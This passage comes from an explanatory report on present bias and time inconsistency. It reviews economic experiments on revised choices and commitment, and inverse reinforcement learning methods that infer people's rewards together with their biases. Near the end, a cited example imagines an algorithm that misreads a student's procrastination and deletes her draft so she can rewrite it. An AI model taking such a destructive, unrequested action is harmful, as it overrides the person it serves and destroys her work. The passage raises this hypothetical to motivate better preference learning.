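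The one effect that survived was that people were more patient when the experimenters postponed both payments by the same amount, which is the reversal between the first two of Halevy's three questions. This effect was unrelated to how unsure people were, did not grow when the questions got harder, and was absent when there was no delay. Complexity may therefore explain most of the curve's shape but leave some real present bias unexplained.

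### Redescribing the outcomes

In the full version of Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the utility function ranks pairs made up of a menu and the dish the agent chooses from it, so a salad eaten with a burger available is a different outcome from a salad eaten without one. They credit the economist Mark Machina with observing in 1989 that preferences that look inconsistent over one set of outcomes can become consistent over a larger set.

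Without further restrictions, this works for any behaviour. The agent in the opening example picks the $110 on day 0 and the $100 on day 30. If we label each payment with the date of the choice, then assign 1 to the two labelled payments that the agent picks and 0 to the two that it rejects, a single function fits both choices. If the agent had made the opposite choices, we could fit them by swapping the numbers. The function also doesn't predict a choice on day 15, because those payments would carry new labels.

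Redescribing the outcomes of an agent's choices explains something only if the new description rules out some of her later choices. Redescription works well for a person who wants wine occasionally but not every day. If the outcome is "a glass of wine after a day without any", the description predicts on which other days she will want a glass. Gul and Pesendorfer's model also rules out some choices, because its Set Betweenness axiom implies that no one prefers a combined menu to both of the menus that make it up. Someone who would rather have a menu of salad and burger than either dish alone, perhaps because she is unsure what she will feel like eating, would refute the model.

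Parts of the enlarged ranking still cannot be tested. If a diner picks soup from a menu of three dishes, no experiment can establish which of the other two she would rather have picked from that same menu, because removing the soup would change the menu.

### The same savings and different wants

Suppose three people have logarithmic utility and save the same 90.5 per cent of their wealth every year. The first discounts exponentially with δ = 0.905. The second is quasi-hyperbolic, with β = ½ and δ = 0.95. The third has δ = 0.95 and no present bias, but immediate spending tempts her, and her cost-of-control parameter is λ = 1. *Time Preferences* gives her savings rate as δ/(1 + (1 − δ)λ), or 0.95/1.05. Their savings would look the same at any interest rate, but the first person is content with her plan, while the other two would save 95 per cent if they could commit in advance.

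An offer of commitment would therefore distinguish the first person from the others, but distinguishing the second from the third takes a more unusual offer. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) show in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* that the two models predict the same spending when β = 1/(1 + λ) but imply different values for some policies. Suppose the second and third people each have $300 to spend over two years, with no interest and δ = 1. Both spend $200 in the first year and $100 in the second. If a pension scheme took $60 from each of them in the first year and paid back $57 in the second, both would spend $198 and then $99.

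If someone offers the scheme before the first year begins, the quasi-hyperbolic person refuses because it leaves her with less to spend in both years. The other person accepts. Spending less lowers her utility by about 0.02, but the scheme also cuts the most she could spend in the first year from $300 to $240. Although she would have spent less than $240 anyway, the lower limit reduces her cost of self-control from 0.41 to 0.19.

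No such offer helps if the woman always gives in to temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer treat this as the limiting case of their model, where resisting is so hard that she always eats the most tempting dish. They show that this case has the same testable implications as Strotz's model of changing preferences. In both, she books the vegetarian restaurant in the morning and would eat the burger at lunchtime if she could. In Strotz's model, the booking helps her morning self but hurts her lunchtime self, who wants the burger. In Gul and Pesendorfer's, her preferences never change, and she is better off without the burger on the menu.

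## What experiments on revised choices and commitment can show

The most direct way to find out whether people's preferences change with time is to ask them to make the same choice twice, once in advance and once when the moment arrives. Some experimenters surprise people with the second choice. Others announce it and let chance decide which choice counts, so people have a reason to take both seriously. Strack and Taubinsky call these experiments revision designs.

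In a classic experiment, reported in *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen asked employees to choose between fruit and junk food for delivery a week later, then let them choose again on the day. About 50 per cent chose the healthy snack in advance but only about 20 per cent did on the day, and far more people switched to junk food than away from it. The experimenters also varied how hungry people were, and appetite at the moment of choosing affected what people ordered for the following week. Someone who orders crisps for next Tuesday because she is hungry now has misjudged her future appetite, which is a different failing from present bias.

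*Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) reports a similar experiment with groceries. The researchers signed up 389 customers of two stores in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles for free home delivery, without telling them that it was an experiment. A week before delivery, each customer spent a fixed budget on foods from a list of 20. The driver brought the order and some extra food, and offered up to four exchanges. When customers were free to exchange, 46 per cent swapped at least one item, and their new baskets had less fruit and vegetables and more calories, mainly from fat.

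Whether the swaps made people worse off depends on which choices one trusts. Sadoff and colleagues estimated how much people valued each food, first from the advance orders and then from the choices at the door. The typical swapper lost about 5 per cent of her utility by the first estimate and gained about as much by the second. By a third estimate, which used only the foods that people never exchanged, half of the swappers lost utility.

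### Money and work

People seem steadier about money. Halevy put his three questions to 117 first-year economics students in Vancouver, asking how much they would need to be paid a week later to give up $100. The students answered for $100 that day and for $100 in four weeks, then answered again four weeks later. On average, they wanted $103.68 to wait a week from the first day and $104.21 to wait a week from week 4. When week 4 arrived, they wanted $104.92. Only the difference between $103.68 and $104.92 is statistically significant.

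Individual students varied a lot around the averages. In week 4, 48 per cent of the students gave exactly the answer they had given in advance, and 60 per cent came within a dollar of it, the smallest difference the lists of choices could measure. In a second experiment, with 59 students, the figures were 42 and 56 per cent. Halevy's conclusion that at least half of his subjects were time consistent therefore depends on treating answers within a dollar of each other as the same. His finding that about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences also depends on this allowance. Without it, the share in the larger group falls from 51 to 41 per cent. A one-sitting experiment would have classed all of the inconsistent students with stationary preferences as consistent, because their two answers in week 0 matched.

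An agent with textbook present bias would demand the same large extra payment for waiting whenever the $100 was immediate, and a smaller one when it was a month off. Only 3 of the 117 students in the larger group and 5 of the 59 in the smaller group fitted this pattern exactly. Of the 61 students in the larger group whose answers changed, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eighteen of the 37 had insisted on immediate payment in every line of at least one list. Halevy suspects that students like these were short of cash, in which case their impatience is not evidence of how they weigh delay.

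Money may also be the wrong thing to test, since people can borrow or save it and need not spend it on the day they get it. Relief from a boring job is much harder to store up. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) therefore had people divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing text, between two weeks. Participants chose in week 1 how much to do in week 2 and how much in week 3, chose again in week 2, and later repeated the whole procedure. The 80 people in the main analysis planned to do roughly half of the work in the earlier week, but cut that share to around 45 per cent when the week came. A companion study of money in the same paper found very little inconsistency.

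Halevy doubts that the contrast between work and money is real. Participants made their first choice about work in the laboratory, with a 10 per cent chance that it would count, and their second online, with a 90 per cent chance. People may treat a choice that will probably take effect differently from one that probably won't, whatever their preferences about time. Reddinger (2025) tested how much this uncertainty matters. Workers split thirty to fifty minutes of tasks across two weeks, choosing two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. Their present bias was far greater when their choices were certain to take effect. This supports Halevy's point that uncertainty about whether a choice will count affects the answers, but it suggests that the uncertainty hides present bias instead of creating it. The evidence comes from a single job-market paper and still needs to be replicated.

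Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) pooled estimates from experiments in which people divide money or work between dates. They found that people are present biased on average, though less so with money than with work. They also found only modest selective reporting of present bias in the studies of work.

### How much a revised choice proves

All of these experiments have the weakness that people learn things in the week between their two choices. Strack and Taubinsky's example of imaginary snackers, each with a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged on the day, shows that consistent people can switch to the unhealthy snack in large numbers. The example reproduces Read and van Leeuwen's figures if we also assume that 62 per cent of the group already know a week ahead how they will feel. A fifth of those who know will be gorged, and they order the healthy snack. The 38 per cent who don't know all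 order it too, as in the original example, so the healthy orders come to 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 per cent. On the day, only the gorged 20 per cent of the whole group want the healthy snack. About 30 per cent of the group have switched to the unhealthy snack and nobody has switched away from it, even though everyone's preferences are consistent.

Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem establishes how extreme the choices must be before an economist can rule out explanations like this. It applies to single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line, such as the number of tasks to do today, and a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite on either side. Preferences between only two options are always single-peaked. Suppose the economist knows how a person ranked all the options in advance and how often she holds each possible ranking on the day. A time-consistent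 person could have produced these rankings unless some option A ranked above another option B in advance but always ranks below it on the day.

Only a complete reversal refutes time consistency. If a person chooses A in advance but B is better in every state she might find herself in, then B is also better on average, and a consistent person would have chosen it in advance. If she still prefers A on a fraction f of days, the economist, who sees how often she prefers each option on the day but not how strongly, cannot rule out consistency. A is better on average if its advantage on those days is more than (1 − f)/f times B's advantage on the others. For the snacks, f is 0.2, so the ratio has to exceed 4, and the example uses 5. If only one person in a hundred still wanted the healthy snack on the day, any ratio above 99 would work.

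With more than two options, the assumed advantages must fit every pair at once. The proof handles this by removing one option at a time, starting with the one the person ranked last in advance. Unless that option beats some other option in every state, which would be a complete reversal, single-peakedness allows its average utility to be lowered without limit while the averages of the other options stay the same. It can therefore be put at the bottom, as the advance ranking requires, and the step repeated with the remaining options.

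If preferences aren't single-peaked, as when people choose among several dishes, the test is a little stricter. Strack and Taubinsky construct a case with six options in which no pair always reverses. Still, no time-consistent person could have these preferences, because in advance she prefers a random draw from three of the options to one from the other three, and on the day she always prefers the opposite.

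The choices of someone who planned to do half of her work this week would thus refute time consistency only if she did less than half every time the week arrived. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision experiment with such a stark pattern, and they conclude in the 2026 published version of their paper that these designs need stronger assumptions than economists had realized.

Sadoff and colleagues tested whether random changes of taste could explain the swaps at the door and rejected that explanation. But their statistical model gives every option some chance of being a person's favourite on the day, and Strack and Taubinsky prove that a time-consistent person could always have produced choices of that sort. The rejection therefore depends on how strong the model assumes the random cravings are.

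The innocent explanation is still unlikely. It requires people to occasionally want the virtuous option very badly, and for a different reason in each experiment, such as a craving for fruit in one and great relief at doing the work early in another. Strack and Taubinsky themselves doubt it is a coincidence that most systematic reversals favour immediate gratification. The experiments give fair reason to believe that some people are present biased, but much weaker reason to trust any particular estimate of how biased they are.

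### One set of choices and many values of β

Strack and Taubinsky show how weak that reason is with a hypothetical person who must divide one unit of work between two weeks. Doing a share x in a given week takes effort θxᵞ, where θ is how hard she finds the work that week and γ is how steeply the effort rises with x. She plans an even split in advance. When the first week arrives, she does 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, which is close to what Augenblick and colleagues observed.

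She divides the work so that a little more effort this week would cost her as much as she thinks it would save next week, after applying β. This gives

(x/(1 − x))ᵞ⁻¹ = β × (expected θ next week)/(θ this week).

If the two weeks are equally hard, β is 45/55, or 0.82, when γ = 2, and (45/55)², or 0.67, when γ = 3. Economists usually calculate β this way, allowing for random differences between the weeks that average out.

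The answer changes if she learns only on the day how hard the first week is. In the example, most weeks are somewhat easier than average and a few are much harder. She planned for the average, so in a typical week she should find the work easier than she had allowed for and do more of it. Since she does less, her present bias must be stronger than it seemed, and with γ = 2 the estimate of β falls to 0.72. If she instead gets news about the second week, that week usually looks easier than she had allowed for, which gives her a good reason to postpone work, so the estimate rises to 0.93.

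| What she learns when the first week arrives | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard both weeks are, each equally uncertain before | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How hard the first week is | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard the second week is | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard the first week is, where doubling it makes the second about 1.4 times as hard | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| How hard the first week is, where doubling it makes the second about 2.8 times as hard | 1.53 | 8.17 |

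Every row fits the same choices perfectly. At β = 0.15 she barely cares about next week's effort, and at 8.17 she minds it eight times as much as today's. The last row is hard to believe, because it assumes that one bad week predicts a disproportionately worse one. But the first three rows describe ordinary ways of learning about one's workload, and their values of β already range from severe present bias to a slight bias towards the future.

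The real choices that Augenblick and colleagues collected leave a narrower range, but it is still too wide to be very useful. Strack and Taubinsky took the experimenters' estimate of β for each person and assumed that the differences between people came from shocks to their tastes. Even after they discarded the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates, any common β between 0.66 and 1.12 remained possible.

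They also checked whether people revised their plans in the same way the second time. If a stable personal trait caused the revisions, the two estimates for each person should be similar. Their correlation was −0.08, and even the top of the confidence interval, 0.15, would mean that stable differences between people explain only about 2 per cent of the variation. For the groceries, that share is between 4 and 11 per cent. Careless answering doesn't seem to be the reason, because people's plans and revised choices were closely correlated within each round, at 0.76 and 0.83. Everyone might still be present biased to the same degree, which would leave no differences to find, but one person's change of mind is poor evidence about her own β.

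### Putting a price on the options

The missing information is how strongly people prefer one option to another, which an experimenter can learn by asking them to name a price. Suppose a woman would pay $1 in advance to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80 per cent chance that she would pay $1 to have the unhealthy snack instead, and a 20 per cent chance that she would pay $5 to have the healthy one. Her average price for the healthy snack is then 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20. If she were time consistent, this average would equal her advance price of $1, because a correct forecast of her tastes would already have taken the rare $5 day into account. Hunger and satiety can't explain the difference, since the average includes their effects.

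The same method gives a value for β. Suppose a person states the lowest wage she would accept for an hour of dull work next week, with the wage due some time after the work. In advance, both the work and the wage are in the future, so β reduces them equally and cancels out. When the week arrives, the work is immediate and β reduces only the wage, so she asks for 1/β times as much. If she asks for $10 in advance and an average of $12.50 when the week comes, her β is 10/12.5 = 0.8. Her wage demands will vary because some weeks are harder than she expected and others easier, but these differences average out.

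This works only if people can state how much they value the options in terms of something whose own value to them stays the same between the two dates. Small sums of money, paid later, nearly meet this condition, because a hard week at work hardly changes what a few dollars will be worth to someone next month. A chore due in a year would also work, since people are unlikely to learn anything this week that changes how much they will mind it. Large sums due soon would not work for someone whose income is uncertain, because she may find out in the meantime that she needs the cash.

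Strack and Taubinsky consider these conditions plausible for the experiment in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin asked people how much work they would do for various wages, and also asked them to predict their later choices. As Sadoff and colleagues summarise the results, people foresee less than a quarter of their own self-control problem. In models of partial naivety, someone with a β of 0.8 would believe it was above 0.95.

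A gap between the advance price and the later one still doesn't prove that preferences changed. The person may have held mistaken beliefs, such as expecting more free time than she had. Or she may have stable preferences but find temptation unpleasant to resist, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, tried to separate present bias from optimism by giving people information about their own past choices, since present-biased people and optimists should respond to it differently. The responses were what one would expect from optimists, and they ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency.

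### Paying to be restrained

Choosing commitment looks like better evidence than revising a choice. A consistent person who expects to learn something during the week would want to keep her options open, so someone who asks to remove some of them seems to expect a conflict with her later self. Several groups of economists have therefore offered people ways to restrict their later choices and counted how many accept.

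Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered bank customers in the Philippines a savings account that limited their own withdrawals. According to Halevy's summary, 28 per cent of the people they questioned gave present-biased answers to hypothetical choices about money, and those answers correlated with opening the account. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed to quit, and 11 per cent signed up. Augenblick and colleagues found that people who cut their early work the most were more likely to want a binding commitment. In the first round, the average estimate of β was 0.86 among those who wanted one and 0.96 among the rest. But inconsistency explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in who wanted to commit.

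Sadoff and colleagues found the opposite relationship. Before later deliveries, they asked customers whether the driver should offer exchanges again or hold them to their orders. Fifty-three per cent chose to be held to their orders, but only 44 per cent of those who had swapped food the first time did, compared with 60 per cent of those who had not. Offering commitment made no detectable difference to the food people ended up with, since it mostly attracted customers who would have kept to their orders anyway.

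Sadoff and colleagues infer that people with the worst self-control are the least aware of it. They may be right, because naive agents see no need for commitment. But people who swap more would also commit less if nobody had a self-control problem and people differed only in how changeable their appetites were. Customers with steady tastes would rarely swap and would lose nothing by committing, while those with varied tastes would swap often and want to keep doing so. The tilt towards fatty food is some evidence for a self-control problem, but no stronger here than in the original revisions.

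Uncertainty also deters people who fully understand their weakness from committing themselves. Suppose a contract forces a woman to exercise every day. On four days in five, she would skip the gym out of laziness without the contract, and by the standards of her plan she gains 1 unit from going. On the fifth day she is ill, and she loses 5 units by going. On average the contract is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 units a day, so she turns it down even though she knows she is present biased.

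A contract that is too weak can be worse than none, because the person who breaks it pays the penalty and doesn't get the benefit. Anett John studied this in another field experiment with savers in the Philippines, *When Commitment Fails* (2020). Sadoff and colleagues report that she found no correlation between people's self-control problems with money and a survey measure of their awareness of them. People who scored high on both were less likely to take a commitment they could later undo. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that these people correctly predicted that they would default. If so, some of the people who see their own inconsistency most clearly refuse to commit.

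People may also accept commitment without being time inconsistent. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that rewarded going to the gym more often and contracts that rewarded going less often. Many people took up both, which no single aim can explain. Some people who accept commitment probably misunderstand the offer or agree to whatever the experimenter proposes. Even a considered acceptance doesn't reveal the direction of the bias, because someone who puts too much weight on the future is also time inconsistent and might pay to stop herself from overworking.

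Combining commitment decisions with revised choices still doesn't show whether people are time consistent, because the decision to commit depends on what people expect to learn, which is also what makes the revised choices ambiguous. Strack and Taubinsky split the participants in the data from Augenblick and colleagues by whether they wanted to commit. Again leaving out the extreme tenths, they found that the first round of choices was compatible with any β from 0.44 to 1.11 for those who wanted commitment and from 0.73 to 1.13 for those who didn't. Either group could therefore be time consistent (β = 1) or substantially present biased.

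### Choices outside experiments

Economists also try to estimate β from everyday choices, such as whether to claim a benefit or attend a medical screening. They observe a person's circumstances and choices over several periods, and work out how each choice changes the circumstances she will face later. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2019), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that this information alone cannot determine β, because for any values of β and δ, some set of utilities for the outcomes in each period will reproduce the observed choices exactly.

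To get further, an economist needs an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that some fact about people affects their future but not what their options are worth to them today. Suppose each month on a welfare benefit uses up part of a limited entitlement, and one woman has six months left while another has thirty. If a payment is worth the same to both of them this month, any difference in how readily they claim must come from the weight they give to the future. One such comparison is enough to estimate δ for people who discount exponentially. Present bias adds a second unknown, so estimating both requires at least two comparisons.

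Abbring and colleagues work out what such comparisons reveal about a sophisticated agent. Two periods of data can reveal only the product βδ, because that is the weight the agent puts on the next period and there is no later period to compare it with. With three periods, the difference that an excluded fact makes to the agent's first choice has the form

A·βδ + B·βδ² + C·β²δ²,

where A, B and C are numbers that the economist can calculate from the data. Two comparisons give two equations, which usually leave at most four possible pairs of β and δ. In that sense the data do identify present bias. But the first and third terms depend only on the product βδ. Everything that separates β from δ comes from the middle term, which tends to move together with the others.

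One study simulated the choices of a million people with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and repeated the exercise 100 times. The estimates of βδ were fairly close to the true value of 0.4, but the separate estimates of β and δ were spread along the curve βδ = 0.4. That curve includes both a severely present-biased person (β = 0.5, δ = 0.8) and a time-consistent one (β = 1, δ = 0.4).

Abbring and colleagues trace the difficulty to the exclusion restriction. Because it holds the value of today's options fixed, the economist never sees a preference reverse, as she could in a laboratory, and has to infer the reversal from how people prepare for their later choices. When they fitted an exponential discount function to the simulated choices, they got a δ of 0.40. An economist who saw only that estimate would think these people were consistent and extremely impatient.

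## Algorithms that infer preferences and biases together

Economists who estimate β are usually interested in the bias itself. Machine learning researchers mostly want the utilities behind a person's behaviour, so that a machine can act on them. They care about biases because an unnoticed bias makes the inferred utilities wrong.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this project to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that a reward function often describes behaviour more concisely than a list of what someone does in every situation. A reward function also carries over to new situations. For example, a car that has inferred a driver's goal can plan its own route on an unfamiliar road, where a car that only copies the driver's turns would have nothing to copy.

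### From actions back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a planner, the procedure, including any biases, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. The researcher assumes a planner and gives each candidate reward function a starting probability. She then calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each candidate and updates the probabilities accordingly. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

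Most researchers assume a noisily rational planner, which chooses well apart from random errors. It takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(α × EU(a)), where EU(a) is the expected utility of a and everything that follows from it. At α = 0 the planner chooses at random, and it makes fewer mistakes as α grows.

Evans and colleagues use the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. Suppose a researcher starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that a cigarette is worth 1 unit more to this man than going without, or 1 unit less. With α = 1, he would smoke on 73 per cent of days under the first hypothesis and 27 per cent under the second. After he has smoked for ten days in a row, the odds that he prefers smoking are about 22,000 to 1. The model predicts his smoking very well, but the inference about what he wants is wrong, and further observation only strengthens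 it.

Now suppose that a cigarette gives him 6 units of pleasure at once and 10 units of harm a day later, and that he discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Without discounting, the cigarette is worth −4 to him. When he lights it, however, it is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1, so he smokes exactly as often as a man who simply likes smoking, and an observer can't tell them apart by their daily smoking. But if someone asks him today whether he wants a cigarette in a week, it is worth 6/8 − 10/9 ≈ −0.36, and he will probably refuse. An algorithm can learn from that refusal only if its hypotheses include a present-biased planner.

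### The café and the donut shops

Evans and colleagues added such planners. Their agent still makes random errors according to the rule above, but the expected utility of an action now depends on its delay d, the number of steps between the present and the action:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

Here s is the agent's situation, U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in it, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. E averages over the possible values of s′ and a′. The delay d is 0 when the agent actually acts. The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the delay they use to predict a′, which is d + 1 for the naive agent and 0 for the sophisticated one.

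The agent can also be wrong about the world. It has a probability for each possible state, such as whether a restaurant is open, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes things. A complete description of an agent, θ, therefore consists of its beliefs, its utilities, its type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), its discount parameter k and its noise parameter α. The algorithm infers all of these at once:

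P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

Before any observations, the program treats every value within a fixed range as equally likely. It divides each range into a grid and tries every combination of values. The posterior covers these combinations, so it shows which utilities go with which biases. The route of Alice, the naive agent who set out for the vegetarian café and stopped for donuts, illustrates this.

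In the model, each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so Alice can be tempted by donuts and then regret eating them. Suppose donuts are worth 10 and then −6, or 4 in total, and the café is worth x both times. Alice starts three steps from one donut shop and seven steps from the café, and a second donut shop is four steps along the route to the café. If k = 1, the nearest donuts are worth 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 to her at the start, and the café is worth x/8 + x/9. Apart from random error, she sets out for the café only if x is above 5.5. When she is one step from the second shop, its donuts are worth 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 and the café is worth x/5 + x/6, so she gives in only if x is below 8.2.

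Alice's route therefore implies that the café is worth between 11 and 16.4 to her in total, compared with 4 for the donuts. Although she ate donuts, the fact that she ate them at the farther shop is evidence that she prefers the café. A time-consistent agent would have gone to the nearer shop if it wanted donuts, and would have kept walking if it wanted the café. If the two shops are equally good and Alice knows about both, the algorithm must infer that she is either naive or very prone to random error.

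The longer route taken by Beth, the sophisticated agent, implies a similar balance. She must like the café enough to make the detour, but not enough to expect to resist the donuts if she went near them. But her route also passes a closed noodle shop. If she believed it was open, she may have been heading there and settled for the café, in which case her detour had nothing to do with temptation. The algorithm also keeps this explanation as a possibility, and it infers that Beth likes noodles only to the extent that she expected to get some.

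In the final example, the same agent makes three trips, eating donuts on two of them and taking Beth's long route to the café on the other. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A version without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café trip as a random error. The 0.59 rises when Evans and colleagues give high levels of random error a lower prior probability.

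### Human judges as the yardstick

The agents in these examples are drawings on a grid, so nobody can check what they really want. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same trips. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought that the agent preferred the café. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but for 50 yes-or-no answers it should be about 14, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that people don't simply count visits, since a large majority would then have said that the agent preferred donuts.

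In another experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips on which Alice or Beth had gone to the café, then rated explanations of her route on a later trip. The highest-rated explanation for Alice was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth that she avoided it. When Evans and colleagues left out the earlier trips, didn't say what the agent knew, and asked people to write their own explanations, both the people and the algorithm favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. Alice might not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, or might have liked the farther one better. The temptation explanation does worse because it requires the café's value to lie within a narrow range, whereas a preference for the farther shop fits many values.

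These experiments test whether the algorithm interprets behaviour as people do, but people could be making the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard for evaluation is a priority for later work. The algorithm also relies on assumptions about what can give an agent utility. Some people in a pilot study suggested that Beth might enjoy a long walk, which the algorithm can't infer if it assumes that only restaurants matter to her.

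### Two systems in place of many selves

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019), by Alexander Peysakhovich, applies the same approach to an agent with two fixed reward functions. System 1 is quick and impulsive, and system 2 is deliberate. As in Fudenberg and Levine's model, the deliberate system makes the choice but incurs a penalty for overruling the impulsive one. Unlike in their model, the impulsive system can look ahead, though it discounts the future more steeply than the deliberate system does.

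Suppose system 1 values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while system 2 values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. Overruling system 1 carries a penalty of ψ times the reward system 1 loses. For a snack now, kale is worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the agent chooses kale if ψ is at most 2. For a snack tomorrow, suppose system 2 multiplies rewards by 0.99 and system 1 by 0.6. Kale is worth 0.99 − 0.6ψ and the donut −0.99, so the agent chooses kale if ψ is at most 3.3. An agent with ψ = 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

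Peysakhovich simulated agents of this kind on a grid with a donut and a smoothie, generating 50 walks from every starting point. Agents that started close to the donut ate it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that they liked donuts, even though he supplied the true discount rates. An assistant that acted on this would offer them a donut rather than nothing, which leaves them worse off by system 2's rewards. The correct two-system model recovered both systems' rewards well.

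Knowing that there are two systems was not always enough to infer the agent's preferences correctly. In one version of the agent, system 1 foresees that system 2 will overrule it later, and in the other it doesn't. When Peysakhovich fitted the model without foresight to agents that had it, he got the same wrong answer as the standard method. Fitting the model with foresight to agents that lacked it still gave the right order of preferences.

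His method also has to assume, rather than infer from the data, which rewards reflect what the agent really wants. It uses system 2's rewards, just as Evans and colleagues assume that the undiscounted utilities are Alice's preferences.

### Inferring the discounting when the rewards are known

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) addresses the reverse problem of inferring a person's discount function when the researcher already knows the rewards. When a person switches from one action to another, the two actions must be equally valuable to her at that moment. The method therefore searches for the discount parameters that bring the two values closest together across all the observed switches. It was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent decides whether to spend its income or save it for interest, and in the other, it moves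 along a line between a small reward nearby and a large one further away. In both, the fit was best near the true parameters. The paper did not test the method on human data.

The agent in these simulations changes course for a different reason from Alice. It discounts a reward because the reward might vanish, at a constant rate the agent does not know. The longer the reward survives, the lower the agent estimates the risk. With a suitable initial belief, its discount function is 1/(1 + t), as in the report's opening example. But on day 30, it values $110 a day later at 110 × 31/32 ≈ $107, because it has learned that the risk is small. It therefore waits, as it planned on day 0. On any given day, its weights on later dates are the original weights multiplied by a single constant, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

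A researcher could thus recover a hyperbolic curve from someone who never breaks a plan, because the curve doesn't show whether she restarts it each day, which is what would lead her to break plans. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) builds on this work and credits Schultheis and colleagues with recognizing that the actions of an agent who discounts hyperbolically but keeps her plans must depend on how much time has passed. It reports that an algorithm designed this way learns faster and earns more reward than an earlier one that ignored elapsed time.

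### When a bias reveals more, and what a wrong model costs

Alice's case suggests that an imperfectly rational person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. If she had walked straight to the café, an observer who knew that donuts were worth 4 to her would have learned only that the café was worth more. From her lapse, the observer could infer that it was worth between 11 and 16.4.

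In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this effect in simulations where the algorithm knew exactly how the person was irrational. They tested eight kinds of irrationality, including random error, optimism and short-sightedness, on small randomly generated problems. For seven of the eight, at least one degree of the bias revealed more about the rewards than perfect rationality did, although many other degrees revealed less. Random error can help because it shows how strongly a person prefers something. A rational person always takes the better option, however small the difference, whereas a noisy one with α = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1 unit and 88 per cent if it is better by 2.

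They found the same thing with a simulated driver merging into traffic, who had one of four reward functions that differed in how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whichever function she had, and her driving supplied only 0.3 per cent of the information needed to identify it. When she planned three steps ahead, she swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her driving supplied half of the information.

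The advantage disappears if the algorithm has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated a biased person as noisily rational, the inferences could be worse than those of an algorithm that ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. The standard algorithm concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)* proves that when a demonstrator departs from the assumed model, no number of extra demonstrations removes the resulting error.

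An approximate model is often good enough. In many of the simulations, an algorithm given the kind of bias but not its degree still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even an algorithm that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness did better. In Peysakhovich's results, however, the wrong version of the right model could fail completely. The work of Chan and colleagues provides little evidence about broken plans, because their "hyperbolic" person discounts future value by its size rather than its delay, and is neither naive nor sophisticated in the sense used here.

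### Learning the bias from data

A researcher often doesn't know which bias to assume. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An algorithm that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

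They therefore tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a person's likely actions. This cannot work without further assumptions, because any behaviour fits any reward function under some planner. In their first method, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. In the second, they had no known rewards, so they first trained the network to imitate a rational agent, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together.

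The people were again simulated, on 14-by-14 grids. The table shows the reward a machine would earn by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could have earned.

| Simulated person | Assumed rational | Assumed noisily rational | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
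| Naive, with random errors | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated, with random errors | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Average of all 12 kinds | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

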